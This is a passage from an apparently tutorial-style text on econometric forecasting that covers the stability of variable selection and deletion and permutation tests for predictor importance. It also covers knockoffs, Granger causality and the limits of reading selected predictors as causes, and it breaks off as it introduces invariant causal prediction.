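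The researchers first chose the penalty for an elastic net by cross-validation, leaving a gap between the fitting and testing data. The gap is the holding period in weeks, rounded up, plus one week, which gives 6 weeks for 30 days and 158 weeks for three years. They then drew 1,000 resamples made of blocks of consecutive data and refitted the elastic net to each with the same penalty. A series passed if the model retained at least one of its versions in 55% of resamples. A version passed if the model retained it in at least half of the resamples that retained its series. They kept the best moving average and the best volatility for each series, and pooled the results from all the holding periods.

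Counting the versions together keeps a series from failing only because its versions replace one another. The second cut guards against a series that passes just because it has eight chances. But together the two cuts admit a version that appears in only 27.5% of resamples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound would also be six times as high with a cut of 0.55 as with a cut of 0.8.

The resampling blocks are much shorter than the overlap between long-horizon returns. Block length in weeks is the cube root of the number of weeks of data, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 20, so 350 weeks of data give 7-week blocks. Returns over two to three years overlap for more than 100 weeks. The long gaps are used when choosing the penalty but not when resampling, so the selection frequencies at long horizons probably look more certain than they are.

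As Zhang and Watts describe it, the selection step uses returns on holdings sold in the same week that the predictors are measured. Only the later Bayesian model, which shrinks the coefficients of the retained predictors, uses future returns. Sentiment is likely to be high after prices have risen, so the sentiment index could also pass the selection step because it reflects past returns.

In the Bayesian model, the 24-week average of the Fear & Greed Index was the most consistent predictor of returns over one to three years. Where its effect was clearly different from zero, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with a fall of 15 to 22 percentage points in the average return of the best-performing quarter of investments. Zhang and Watts describe this as high stability across the eight baskets. But the selection step never retained that average for XRP or for the basket of 378 coins,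 where it retained the index's volatility instead. Cryptocurrency prices also tend to move together, so the eight baskets are not independent tests. The results support further testing of sentiment as a predictor more than they support the 24-week average in particular.

### An index of stability

A researcher who wants to compare the stability of two methods needs one number for the whole list. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, reviewed 15 measures and found that none had all five properties they considered desirable. One of these properties is a correction for chance. Two random lists of eight predictors drawn from the same ten candidates share 6.4 on average, so a high overlap can be due to chance.

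Their index compares how much each predictor's selection varies with how much it would vary if the method chose at random:

index = 1 − (average of sⱼ²) / ((k/p)(1 − k/p))

Here k is the average number of retained predictors and p is the number of candidates. If predictor j is retained in a fraction fⱼ of the M resamples, its selection variance sⱼ² is M/(M − 1) × fⱼ(1 − fⱼ). The index is 1 if every list is identical and about 0 if the choices are random. Nogueira and colleagues rate values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent.

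Suppose there are ten candidate predictors and ten resamples. The method retains C every time, along with A in five resamples and B in the other five. C and the seven predictors that are never retained each have a variance of zero. A and B each have a variance of 10/9 × 0.25 = 0.278, so the average over all ten candidates is 0.056. Each list has two predictors, so the denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the index is 1 − 0.056/0.16, or about 0.65.

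If A and B are near-duplicates and the researcher counts them as one group, every resample retains C and the group, and the index rises to 1. This value shows that the forecast consistently uses C and the information that A and B share, while the lower value without grouping shows that the data do not settle which of A and B to name. *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to measure stability when predictors are correlated.

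Nogueira and colleagues also provide a confidence interval, but it treats the resamples as independent and can fail when there are few resamples. In the example, the interval has zero width because every list contributes the same amount to the formula. If A and B each truly had a 50% chance of selection, the correct index would be 0.69, which lies outside the interval.

The index can be high even when some predictors on the list are unstable. If ten of 130 candidates always appear and an eleventh place alternates between predictors A and B, the index is about 0.95. If the researcher's main claim is about A, its selection frequency of 50% matters more than the index. Stability can also conflict with accuracy, as *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* notes. A method that retained the same predictor whatever the data would score 1, even if its forecasts were poor.

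### Selection frequencies and inclusion probabilities

A selection frequency measures how often one method, with one penalty, retains a predictor in subsamples half the size of the data. This differs from a posterior inclusion probability, which is the probability that the predictor's coefficient is non-zero. Both lie between 0 and 1, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann compare their cutoff for selection frequencies to the 0.5 cutoff of the median probability model.

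The relationship is easy to calculate for uncorrelated predictors. The half-sample estimates scatter around the full-sample estimate with a standard deviation about equal to the full-sample standard error. The table assumes 200 observations, noise with standard deviation 1, a LASSO that shrinks every half-sample estimate toward zero by 0.15, and a spike-and-slab prior whose slab has standard deviation 0.3.

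| Full-sample estimate, in standard errors | Selection frequency | Inclusion probability, prior 10% | Inclusion probability, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 19% |
| 1 | 13% | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | 45% | 14% | 60% |
| 3 | 81% | 64% | 94% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% | 99.8% |

All three columns rise with the estimate, but only the inclusion probabilities depend on a prior, and only the selection frequency depends on the penalty. If the LASSO subtracted 0.10 instead, the selection frequency in the third row would be 72%, so a selection frequency of 81% does not mean that the predictor has an 81% probability of being relevant.

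The calculation also shows how uncertain a selection frequency is. If the true coefficient equals the LASSO's cutoff of 0.15, the full-sample estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the cutoff. An estimate one standard error above the cutoff gives a selection frequency of 84%, and an estimate one standard error below gives 16%. Across repeated datasets, the frequency is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, so the predictor has a 20% chance of passing an 80% threshold.

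Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2024), in *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities*, combine stability selection with prior knowledge. They argue that how often a predictor is selected is not the probability that it is relevant. They give each predictor's selection probability a Beta(a, b) prior, a distribution over values from 0 to 1 in which a and b work like earlier counts of selections and non-selections. If the method selects the predictor in n of B half-samples, the posterior is Beta(a + n, b + B − n).

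The prior is based on an expert's answers to two questions: how much weight prior knowledge should have, up to 50%, and what share of the half-samples the expert expects to retain the predictor. Suppose 80 of 100 half-samples retain it. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is 79%. If the expert chooses a weight of 50% and expects 20% of half-samples to retain the predictor, the prior adds 20 selections and 80 non-selections, which lowers the mean to 50%.

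This makes the expert's influence easy to see, but the reported uncertainty is misleading. The method treats the half-samples as independent experiments, although they all reuse the same data. With a flat prior, 80 selections out of 100 give a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, and 800 out of 1,000 narrow it to about 77% to 82%. Drawing more half-samples gives a more precise estimate of the selection frequency in this dataset but adds no evidence about the predictor. A new dataset could give a very different frequency, as the borderline example shows. The count of LASSO selections also depends on the penalty, so it is not enough to justify calling the result a probability of relevance.

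A researcher who already has a spike-and-slab model can instead refit it to each half-sample and report how much the inclusion probabilities vary. The posterior describes the uncertainty within one dataset under the model, and the variation across half-samples separately shows how much the result depends on particular observations.

### Stable lists that are wrong

Resampling detects only choices that change from sample to sample, so it misses an error that occurs in every sample. In the earlier example of the irrepresentable condition, a LASSO with a penalty of 0.1 retained an irrelevant predictor along with the two relevant ones. With enough data to make sampling error negligible, the LASSO retains all three in every half-sample. The irrelevant predictor then has a selection frequency of 100%, and the stability index is 1 if the LASSO always excludes the other candidates.

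Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed the randomised LASSO for this problem. In each fit, it increases the penalty on some predictors at random. Suppose it doubles each penalty with probability one half. The irrelevant predictor then enters when its own penalty is not doubled or when all three penalties are doubled, which happens in five of the eight equally likely combinations. Its selection frequency falls to 62.5%, while both relevant predictors still appear every time. A cutoff of 0.8 now excludes it, but 0.6 does not.

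Random penalties cannot help when the dataset lacks the variable that matters. In the bank lending example, willingness to lend causes growth, but the dataset does not include it. If the dataset contains only one survey of bank managers and 200 observations, the survey's coefficient is about nine standard errors from zero even in a half-sample. Practically every resample would retain the survey under any reasonable penalty or prior, even though it does not cause growth.

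## Checking whether the forecast needs the predictor

A forecast may not need a predictor, even if every resample retains it. In the bank lending example, almost any method would retain both surveys given enough data, yet the forecast barely worsens without the second. To claim that the forecast needs a predictor, a researcher has to remove it and measure how much the forecast worsens.

### The deletion test

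1. Choose the outcome, horizon, measure of loss and test period before seeing any results.
2. At each forecast date, fit the model to the data available at the time, with all the candidate predictors, and record the forecast error.
3. Remove the predictor and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty or prior scale and the selection of predictors.
4. Compare the average losses. The standard error of the difference should allow for correlation between successive forecast errors.

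The full refit in step 3 lets other candidates replace the missing predictor. The two near-duplicates from earlier had a correlation of 0.99, coefficients of 0.25 each and noise of variance 1. Suppose the LASSO retained only the first. If the researcher deletes it and re-estimates the model using only the other retained predictors, the forecast loses both near-duplicates and its error variance rises by about 25%. If the researcher instead refits using all the other candidates, the second near-duplicate replaces the first with a coefficient of about 0.50, and the variance rises by only 0.12%. The smaller figure measures whether the forecast needs the first predictor.

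With limited data, deleting one of the two can improve the forecast, because there is one fewer coefficient to estimate. For least squares with 200 observations, deleting one lowers the expected squared error from 1.010 to 1.006, but deleting both raises it to 1.249. A researcher who tested only one predictor at a time would conclude that neither matters.

The long and short interest rates show the opposite pattern. If growth depends on the spread between them, as in the earlier example, and the noise has variance 1, deleting either rate raises the error variance by 24%, and deleting both raises it by 25%. Adding the separate effects therefore doesn't give the effect of deleting the group, so the researcher has to test the group directly. With 130 candidates there are 8,385 pairs alone, so it is best to define a few groups in advance.

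Small losses take many forecasts to detect. Ignoring estimation error, the expected loss from deleting both near-duplicates reaches two standard errors after about 72 independent forecasts. The expected loss from deleting just one reaches that level after about 13,000, or more than a thousand years of monthly data. A deletion test that finds no significant loss is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is irrelevant. A confidence interval for the loss is more useful because it shows how much accuracy the forecaster could be giving up.

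Kohns and Szendrei's claim about downside risk could be tested by removing all the interest-rate series from the 229 candidates, refitting the model of the lower tail every quarter, and comparing the tail-weighted scores with and without those series. But their sample allows only about 150 forecasts, and so few outcomes fall in the lower tail that one recession could decide the result.

### Permuting a predictor without refitting

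Permutation keeps the fitted equation and shuffles one predictor's values across observations, so they no longer match the outcomes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the predictor, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the error. They point out that retention by the LASSO does not show how much a model relies on a variable. The deletion test does not show this either, because it compares two different models.

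For a linear model with two predictors and squared error, their formula is

model reliance = 1 + (2/e) × β₁ × [Cov(y, x₁) − β₂ Cov(x₁, x₂)]

where e is the model's expected squared error before shuffling. For the first near-duplicate, Cov(y, x₁) is 0.4975 and β₂ Cov(x₁, x₂) is 0.2475, so the reliance is 1 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.125. Shuffling raises the error by 12.5%, about a hundred times as much as deletion does. The fixed equation can't shift weight to the other predictor, and the shuffled values also add noise to the forecast.

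An equation with coefficients of 0.5 and 0 forecasts almost as well, with an error variance of 1.001. Shuffling its first predictor raises the error by 50%, and shuffling its second has no effect. Permutation results therefore apply only to the equation tested. They help a forecaster who will keep using that equation and wants to know which series must be accurate, but they do not show that another forecaster would need the same series.

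### The range of importance across near-equal models

Models that forecast almost equally well are common in economics, as the industrial production data showed. Fisher and colleagues consider every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most a small amount, ε, above that of a reference model. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. "Model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

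If the top of the range is low, a forecaster can discard the predictor with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. The table applies this to the near-duplicates. The class is all linear models, and a model counts as good if its error is at most 1% above the best possible. Each entry is the percentage rise in squared error.

| Predictor removed or shuffled | Deletion | Shuffling, coefficients 0.25 and 0.25 | Shuffling, coefficients 0.5 and 0 | Shuffling, range across near-equal models |
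|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% | 0 to 180% |
| Second | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0% | 0 to 180% |
| Both together | 25% | 50% | 50% | 39% to 59% |

Some good models do not rely on the first predictor and others rely on it heavily, but all rely on the pair. The 180% figure comes from an equation few forecasters would use, with coefficients of about 0.96 and −0.46. Limiting the sum of squared coefficients to 0.25 lowers the top of each predictor's range to 57% but leaves the pair's range unchanged.

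To apply the method to a forecasting regression, a researcher has to choose three things:

- **The class of models.** Fisher and colleagues show how to compute the range for linear models with a limit on the squared coefficients. When there are more predictors than observations, this limit is essential. Without it, some equations fit the past data perfectly, and the ratio would then divide by zero.
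- **The reference model.** This can be the model that the forecaster would otherwise use, fitted to earlier data.
- **The tolerance.** This should be the largest loss of accuracy that would make no practical difference to the user of the forecast.

A simpler version uses equations that the researcher has already fitted with different priors, codings or half-samples. The researcher keeps those that forecast within the tolerance and shuffles the predictor in each to see how much accuracy falls. These equations are only some of the models within the tolerance, so the true range of that fall is at least as wide as the range across them, apart from sampling error. If even one of them forecasts well without the predictor, the researcher can't say that every good forecast needs it.

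Fisher and colleagues describe their confidence bounds as impractically wide and use resampling to measure uncertainty in their applications. They assume independent observations, but observations in economic series are rarely independent, so a forecaster would need to resample in blocks.

### Choosing a lag by forecast error

Researchers often compare forecast errors to decide how many months a predictor takes to affect the outcome. *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?* (Qian and Qian, 2026) studies when this comparison finds the right lag. In the paper's simplest case, the outcome depends on one input from d periods earlier, plus normal noise with variance σ². The margin, Δ, is the increase in expected squared error from using the wrong lag instead of the right one.

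If the two lags are equally likely in advance and the researcher knows the coefficient and the noise variance, the best procedure picks the wrong lag with probability

Φ(−√(nΔ)/(2σ))

where n is the number of observations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that the wrong lag raises the squared error by just 1%. The probability of a mistake is then 24% with 200 observations, 6% with 1,000 and 0.6% with 2,500. The wrong lag forecasts almost as well in all three cases, but a tiny average difference becomes strong evidence when it recurs over thousands of observations.

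Forecast errors can still help find the lag. In this simple case, the best procedure is to choose the lag with the smaller sum of squared errors over the whole sample. The margin is decisive only if it is large compared with its uncertainty, and few economic datasets are long enough for a 1% margin to meet that standard.

Refitting makes the margin smaller. In a second model, the outcome also depends on its own previous value, and the researcher re-estimates all the coefficients for each candidate lag. The previous outcome and the wrong lag can then partly replace the right lag. In one of Qian and Qian's examples, the margin is 0.069 when only the wrong lag acts as a substitute and 0.046 after a full refit.

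They also derive a condition that guarantees the right lag is chosen. A lag's ideal loss is the error it would have with the best possible coefficients and unlimited test data. Let τ be the largest gap between estimated and ideal loss across the candidate lags. The right lag is always chosen if its ideal loss is more than 2τ below that of the next-best lag. Suppose that τ is 0.02 and the right lag's ideal loss is 1.00. If the next-best lag's ideal loss is 1.05, the estimates in the worst case are 1.02 for the right lag and 1.03 for the other, so the right lag is still chosen. If the next-best lag's ideal loss is 1.03, the estimates could be 1.02 and 1.01, and the wrong lag would be chosen.

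Qian and Qian checked this in 450,000 simulated samples. No choices were wrong in the 97,238 samples where the margin exceeded 2τ, as the proof requires. In the rest, 19.48% were wrong, but that percentage depends on the mix of simulated conditions, so it isn't an error rate a forecaster should expect. In a deliberately difficult test with fitted models, 38% of choices were wrong, and fewer than 2% of cases met the 2τ condition.

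The bound is hard to compute in practice because it depends on the ideal losses. Qian and Qian know these only because they designed the simulations, and a forecaster who knew them would already know which lag is best. The bound can also be much stricter than necessary. With 100 independent test forecasts and noise of variance 1, the average squared noise has a standard error of 0.14. If a calm test period makes every estimated loss 0.14 too low, τ is at least 0.14 and the guarantee requires a margin above 0.28, even though a shared error can't change the candidates' ranking. A forecaster can instead directly estimate the uncertainty of the difference in losses, which is more practical but gives no guarantee.

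### Knockoffs

A predictor can contain information that the others lack even if deleting it barely changes the forecast error. A test for that information checks whether the predictor is useful given the others. Saying that it is useful in this sense is a weaker claim than saying that the forecast needs it.

A researcher can compare each predictor with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other predictors as the original. The copies are generated without using the outcome, so they contain no extra information about it. They are a tougher benchmark than the random noise predictors that Fava and Lopes added, because they imitate the correlations that can make an irrelevant predictor look useful. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced the method for linear models with at least as many observations as variables, where it controls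 the expected share of selected predictors that are irrelevant (the false discovery rate).

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data*, describe a version based on the LASSO:

1. Fit the LASSO to all the predictors and their knockoffs together.
2. For each predictor, calculate W, the absolute value of its coefficient minus that of its knockoff.
3. Find the smallest cutoff t at which (1 + number of predictors with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no larger than the target rate.
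4. Select the predictors with W ≥ t.

The knockoff of an irrelevant predictor is as likely to score higher than the original as lower. The number of predictors with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant predictors have W above t and are selected. The rule adds one to this estimate and divides by the number selected to estimate the rate of false selections. If 20 predictors have W above t and one has W below −t, the estimated rate is 2/20, or 10%. Because the numerator is always at least one, a target of 10% means that the rule selects at least ten predictors or none. It is therefore unsuitable at that target when only five predictors help to forecast the outcome.

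Knockoffs don't solve the problem of near-duplicate predictors. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and the researcher gives both knockoffs the same correlation with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.98. The LASSO can then hardly distinguish each predictor from its knockoff, so neither predictor is likely to score much higher than its knockoff.

Time series create two further problems. The standard method assumes independent observations, but economic series usually resemble their own recent past. If the researcher generates each month's knockoffs separately, they may not reproduce this persistence, which makes them a poor benchmark. Chi and colleagues show that the false discovery rate may then exceed its target. The method also requires knowing the joint distribution of the predictors. When the candidate predictors include past values of the outcome, a researcher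 who knew that distribution would already know which past values matter.

Chi and colleagues address the dependence by dividing the data into subsets of widely spaced observations. With four subsets, the first contains months 1, 5, 9 and so on. They apply knockoffs to each subset and combine the results using what they call a sophisticated form of majority voting. Their method also works with an estimated distribution of the predictors. The false discovery rate approaches its target in large samples if the dependence fades quickly enough and the estimated distribution is accurate enough. But with 200 months of data, each of four subsets would have only 50 observations for comparing perhaps 130 predictors with 130 knockoffs.

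Because the copies are random, two researchers with the same data can also get different lists. *Robust Knockoffs for Controlling False Discoveries* (2022), which studies how much investors recover from defaulted bonds, warns that the lists can vary greatly when predictors are highly correlated or dependent over time. It proposes repeating the procedure on many subsamples and ranking the predictors by how often they are selected.

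### A conditional-independence test for changing time series

A different approach tests whether a predictor and the later outcome are still related after accounting for the other predictors. Wieck-Sosa, Haddad and Ramdas (2025), in *The Dynamic Generalized Covariance Measure for Conditional Independence Testing*, developed a test that allows relationships to be nonlinear and to change over time. For a forecast h periods ahead, it works as follows:

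1. Predict today's value of the predictor from the other predictors, with a regression whose shape can change over time, and keep the errors.
2. Predict the outcome h periods ahead from the same other predictors, and keep those errors.
3. Multiply the two errors for each date. If the predictor adds nothing, the products should average about zero.
4. Add up the products from the start of the sample to each date, and find the largest absolute total.
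5. Simulate the totals that chance alone would produce, allowing for changing variance and correlation over time. Reject independence at the 5% level if the actual maximum exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The running total in step 4 matters when a relationship changes sign. If the products average 0.2 in the first half of the sample and −0.2 in the second, they add up to zero over the whole sample, but the running total peaks in the middle.

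The test can miss an informative predictor. For example, if very high and very low values of the predictor raise the outcome equally, the errors can be uncorrelated. Wieck-Sosa and colleagues suggest also testing transformed variables, such as squares, as long as the researcher chooses the transformations without using the test data. The test also depends on accurate regressions in the first two steps. If they don't fully remove the influence of the other predictors, the errors can be correlated for that reason alone.

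In simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations, the test's false rejection rate stayed close to the intended 5%, while the rates of two existing tests did not. But these simulations controlled for only one other variable. Estimating flexible regressions that change over time would be far harder with 129 other predictors and a few hundred months of data.

Wieck-Sosa and colleagues applied the test to 845 daily returns on four stock indices. The US and Hong Kong indices were related on the same day, with a p-value of 0.032 after adjustment for the number of tests. When the test accounted for the UK index, the p-value rose to 0.797. The US and UK indices remained related when the test accounted for the Hong Kong index (p = 0.005). Wieck-Sosa and colleagues suggest that prices in the UK market, which closes later, reflect the day's news from Hong Kong. This is plausible, but the original evidence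 of a link between the US and Hong Kong indices was modest. The Japanese index had no significant link to the US index, yet accounting for it instead of the UK index also raised the US-Hong Kong p-value above 0.05, to 0.136.

They also propose using such tests to find a minimal set of predictors that leaves the others with nothing to add to the forecast, but they do not try this on a forecasting problem. Correlated predictors would again need to be tested in groups. Each of the two near-duplicates has a coefficient only half a standard error from zero in 200 observations, so a test of either one given the other would probably find nothing. The test can handle several series at once, so a researcher can check whether the pair adds information to the remaining predictors.

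## When a retained predictor can be called a cause

A predictor can contain information that no other series has, improve every forecast, and still have no effect on the outcome. Forecast errors cannot show whether changing the predictor would change the outcome, because they come from data in which no one made that change.

### Why the best forecasting set is not the set of causes

Suppose firms' access to credit, f, has variance 1 and raises next quarter's growth one for one. The government controls f through a lending programme, but its official records of the programme, d, contain errors with variance 1. Lenders advertise more when credit is easy, so the number of advertisements, p, follows f with errors of variance only 0.1. The advertisements have no effect on growth, and no one observes f directly.

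The best forecast weights each series by the inverse of its error variance, which gives d a weight of 1 and p a weight of 10. Adding 1 for the variance of f brings the total to 12. Dividing each weight by that total gives coefficients of 1/12, or 0.08, on d and 10/12, or 0.83, on p.

| Change | Change in the forecast | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|
| The government expands the programme by one unit | +0.92 | +1 |
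| A clerk adds one unit to the programme's records | +0.08 | 0 |
| Someone pays for one unit of extra advertisements | +0.83 | 0 |

The forecast works well when the government uses the programme, because the advertisements respond to it. But the coefficient on the programme is a twelfth of its true effect, and the large coefficient is on the advertisements, which have no effect on the outcome.

Shrinkage makes the list more misleading. After standardising, the coefficients are 0.12 on d and 0.87 on p. A LASSO that subtracts 0.2 from the coefficient of an uncorrelated predictor drops the programme (d) and keeps the advertisements (p). A deletion test would support that choice, because if growth also contains noise of variance 1, dropping d raises the variance of the forecast error only from 1.083 to 1.091, while dropping p raises it to 1.5.

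Recording d more accurately would help, but collecting more data would not, because the estimates approach 0.08 and 0.83 as the sample grows. If the errors in d had a variance of 0.1, both coefficients would be 0.48, and if the records were perfect, the coefficients would be 1 on d and 0 on p. The coefficients depend on how accurately each series measures access to credit, not on the effect of changing that series.

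A model can also drop a cause because its effect runs through another predictor. Suppose a one-point rise in mortgage rates lowers building permits by 0.8 units, and each unit of permits raises construction in the next quarter by 0.5. The rate rise then lowers construction by 0.4. If mortgage rates have no other effect on construction, their coefficient is exactly zero once permits are in the regression. Dropping them is right for the forecast, but it doesn't mean that mortgage rates have no effect on construction.

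Asset prices pose a different problem because they reflect expectations. Investors buy shares when they expect growth, so share prices can rise before growth does even if they don't affect it. Central banks also act on expectations. Suppose a central bank foresees demand, g, which has variance 1, and sets its interest rate, r, to 0.8g plus an unrelated part with variance 0.36. Next quarter's growth is g − 0.5r plus noise, so a higher rate lowers growth. Yet a regression of growth on the interest rate gives a coefficient of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, because the bank raises rates when it expects strong demand.

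Interest rates in Kohns and Szendrei's model of the lower tail could have a misleading sign for the same reason.

### Granger causality

Economists often describe predictive relationships in terms of Granger causality, a term Clive Granger introduced in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the remaining information provides. Despite its name, this is a statement about forecasts. When a direct forecasting model that already includes past growth retains a predictor, that is roughly evidence that the predictor Granger-causes growth.

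Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017) note in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* that the order of events lets researchers infer causes from regressions if no variable affects another within the same period. Next quarter's growth, for example, can't change this quarter's advertisements. But the order of events does not rule out a common cause. In the example, the advertisements Granger-cause growth only because the dataset lacks an exact measure of access to credit, which affects both.

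A real cause can also fail the test. If the central bank set its rate to exactly 2g, growth would be g − 0.5 × 2g plus noise, which is only noise. The interest rate would not help to forecast growth, because the bank would be using it to offset g completely.

### Choosing controls for one effect

To estimate an effect, researchers usually choose one predictor in advance, called the treatment, and use other variables as controls. They then have to argue that, among cases with the same values of the controls, differences in the treatment are as good as random. The controls therefore have to account for confounders, variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome. The controls that best forecast the outcome may not account for them.

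In *Machine Labor*, Angrist and Frandsen (2019) compare the earnings of US graduates about 20 years after they started college. Those from private colleges earned about 23% more than those from public ones. Controlling for test scores, class rank, parents' income and similar characteristics reduced the gap to about 15%. Comparing graduates who had applied to and been admitted by similarly selective colleges reduced it to about zero. This last model explained about 6% of the variation in earnings, less than the model with test scores and family background. Angrist and Frandsen still consider its estimate the better guide to the effect of a private college, because a student's applications and admissions reflect ambition and ability.

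### How shrinking the controls biases the effect

Even when the dataset contains the right controls, shrinking their coefficients can bias the estimated effect of the treatment. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, call this regularization-induced confounding. Suppose that a model has one treatment, whose coefficient the prior does not shrink, and one control with a true coefficient of β. If the prior removes a share κ of the control's coefficient, the treatment absorbs part of what is missing:

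bias in the treatment effect = κ × b × β

where b is the coefficient from regressing the control on the treatment. The bias does not depend on the size of the treatment effect, so it can easily swamp a small one.

Hahn and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 observations each. The treatment had an effect of 0.1. One control also had a coefficient of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment, so omitting it would bias the estimated treatment effect by 0.07. Another relevant control and 49 irrelevant ones were unrelated to the treatment. The prior on the controls was very similar to the horseshoe.

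| Method | Average bias | Average length of interval | Intervals that contain the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the controls in the outcome equation | 0.048 | 0.077 | 35% |
| Least squares | 0.001 | 0.179 | 96% |
| Two-equation model | 0.002 | 0.175 | 96% |

A bias of 0.048 implies that the prior removed about two-thirds of the important control's coefficient on average. The worst estimates also looked the most precise, because their intervals were less than half as long as those from least squares.

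The two-equation model is Hahn and colleagues' remedy:

treatment = Xγ + ε

outcome = α × (treatment − Xγ) + Xδ + ν

Here X contains the controls and α is the effect of the treatment. The term in brackets is the part of the treatment that the controls do not predict. The model shrinks γ and δ. Shrinking δ does little harm to the estimate of α because the bracketed term is nearly uncorrelated with the controls, which makes b close to zero. The data on the treatment also limit how far the prior can shrink γ. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) applies a related idea to more flexible models and reports that adding an estimate of the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the controls, reduces the bias.

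Unlike the problem with d and p, this bias fades as data accumulate, because the prior shrinks each coefficient less. But economic forecasters rarely have 1,000 observations. A forecasting model usually also shrinks the treatment's coefficient, so its estimate of the treatment's effect can be too high or too low.

### Double selection

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, use the LASSO only to choose the controls, not to estimate the effect:

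1. Use the LASSO to select controls that predict the treatment.
2. Use the LASSO to select controls that predict the outcome, leaving the treatment out of this regression.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control selected in either step, by least squares. The researcher can add other controls that theory suggests.

Hahn and colleagues' simulation shows why both selections matter. In the outcome equation without the treatment, the important control has a coefficient of 0.17, so a LASSO with a cutoff of 0.2 would usually omit it. Its coefficient in the treatment equation is 0.7, so the LASSO would select it there. Double selection omits a control only if neither step selects it, in which case both coefficients are probably small. If the treatment has no effect and both coefficients are below 0.2, omitting the control causes a bias of at most about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

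The method therefore does not need to select exactly the right controls, but it relies on three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as random given the candidate controls, a few of those controls must capture nearly all of the confounding, and the observations must be independent. Quarterly data on one economy are not independent, so Belloni and colleagues' results do not directly apply to a typical forecasting dataset.

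Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to an earlier study of abortion and crime that had used eight controls. Their method selected 8 to 14 controls, depending on the type of crime. The most important was each state's initial abortion rate, and once they included it, the estimated effect of abortion became imprecise. They conclude that the data cannot separate the effect of abortion from that of some other persistent difference between states. Kolesár and colleagues found that the estimates also depend on how the controls are coded.

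### When double selection misses confounders

*Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) shows that both LASSO steps can miss the same important controls, even in large samples. In the paper's main simulations, the treatment had no effect, and five controls influenced both treatment and outcome with coefficients of 1. Only the size of the datasets and the spread of the controls changed between simulations. The last column of the table gives the bias this design implies.

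| Observations | Candidate controls | Standard deviation of each control | Relevant controls usually selected | Bias, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.05 | None | 0.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.15 | None | 2.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.50 | All | About 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 | None | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.15 | All | About 0 |

Controls that barely vary cause little confounding, and double selection finds those that vary a lot. The main risk comes from controls that vary moderately, because double selection can miss them and omitting them can still bias the estimated effect. With a bias of 2.3 standard errors, a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only about 38% of the time.

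Standardising the controls does not solve this, because selection depends on each control's coefficient multiplied by its standard deviation, and rescaling leaves that product unchanged. Wüthrich and Zhu mention rare categories and slowly changing time series as common sources of limited variation, and many economic predictors are of this kind.

The result can also depend heavily on the penalty. With 200 observations, raising a recommended penalty by half produced biases more than four times the standard deviation of the estimate. Halving the penalty worked well when the treatment had no effect but could create bias when it had an effect. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest raising the recommended penalty as a check, because an estimate that hardly changes is more likely to be reliable. When there are fewer controls than observations, they also recommend least squares, as Kolesár and colleagues do,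 though its intervals are somewhat wider.

Angrist and Frandsen's results are more encouraging. They applied double selection to the earnings data, with more than 14,000 graduates and 384 candidate controls. Three ways of choosing the penalty retained 18, 100 and 112 controls, but the estimated effect of a private college was similar each time. With 18 controls, the estimate was about 4%, and its standard error was the same size. Choosing controls only by how well they predicted earnings was riskier. For highly selective colleges, one such version kept a single control and gave a much larger estimate than the other methods.

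Angrist and Frandsen see the large changes in the selected controls as a warning against interpreting the controls' coefficients. All the predictors that a forecasting model retains have coefficients of this kind, because the modeler has not singled out any predictor for a causal design.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the earnings data, least squares with all the usable controls gave estimates similar to those from double selection, so this was an easy case for double selection. Wüthrich and Zhu also found broadly similar results from the two methods when they estimated the effect of eligibility for a retirement savings plan on wealth in a full sample of 9,915 households. They found large biases when they drew samples of 400 to 1,600 households from the same data. Kohns and Szendrei's data are closer to these small samples, and with 229 predictors and only 200 quarters,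 least squares with all the controls can't be used as a check.

Double selection also can't fix a bad choice of candidate controls. Angrist and Frandsen stress that a control must not be an outcome of the treatment. In the credit example, a researcher might take the recorded lending programme as the treatment and include advertisements among the candidate controls. The advertisements predict both the programme and growth, so double selection would keep them, and the estimated effect would be 0.08. Excluding them would raise the estimate to 0.5, which is still half the true effect because of errors in the records.

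### Invariant causal prediction

A different approach looks for causes without choosing a treatment first. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the system change. They compare data from different environments, such as an experiment and ordinary observation, or two places with different conditions:

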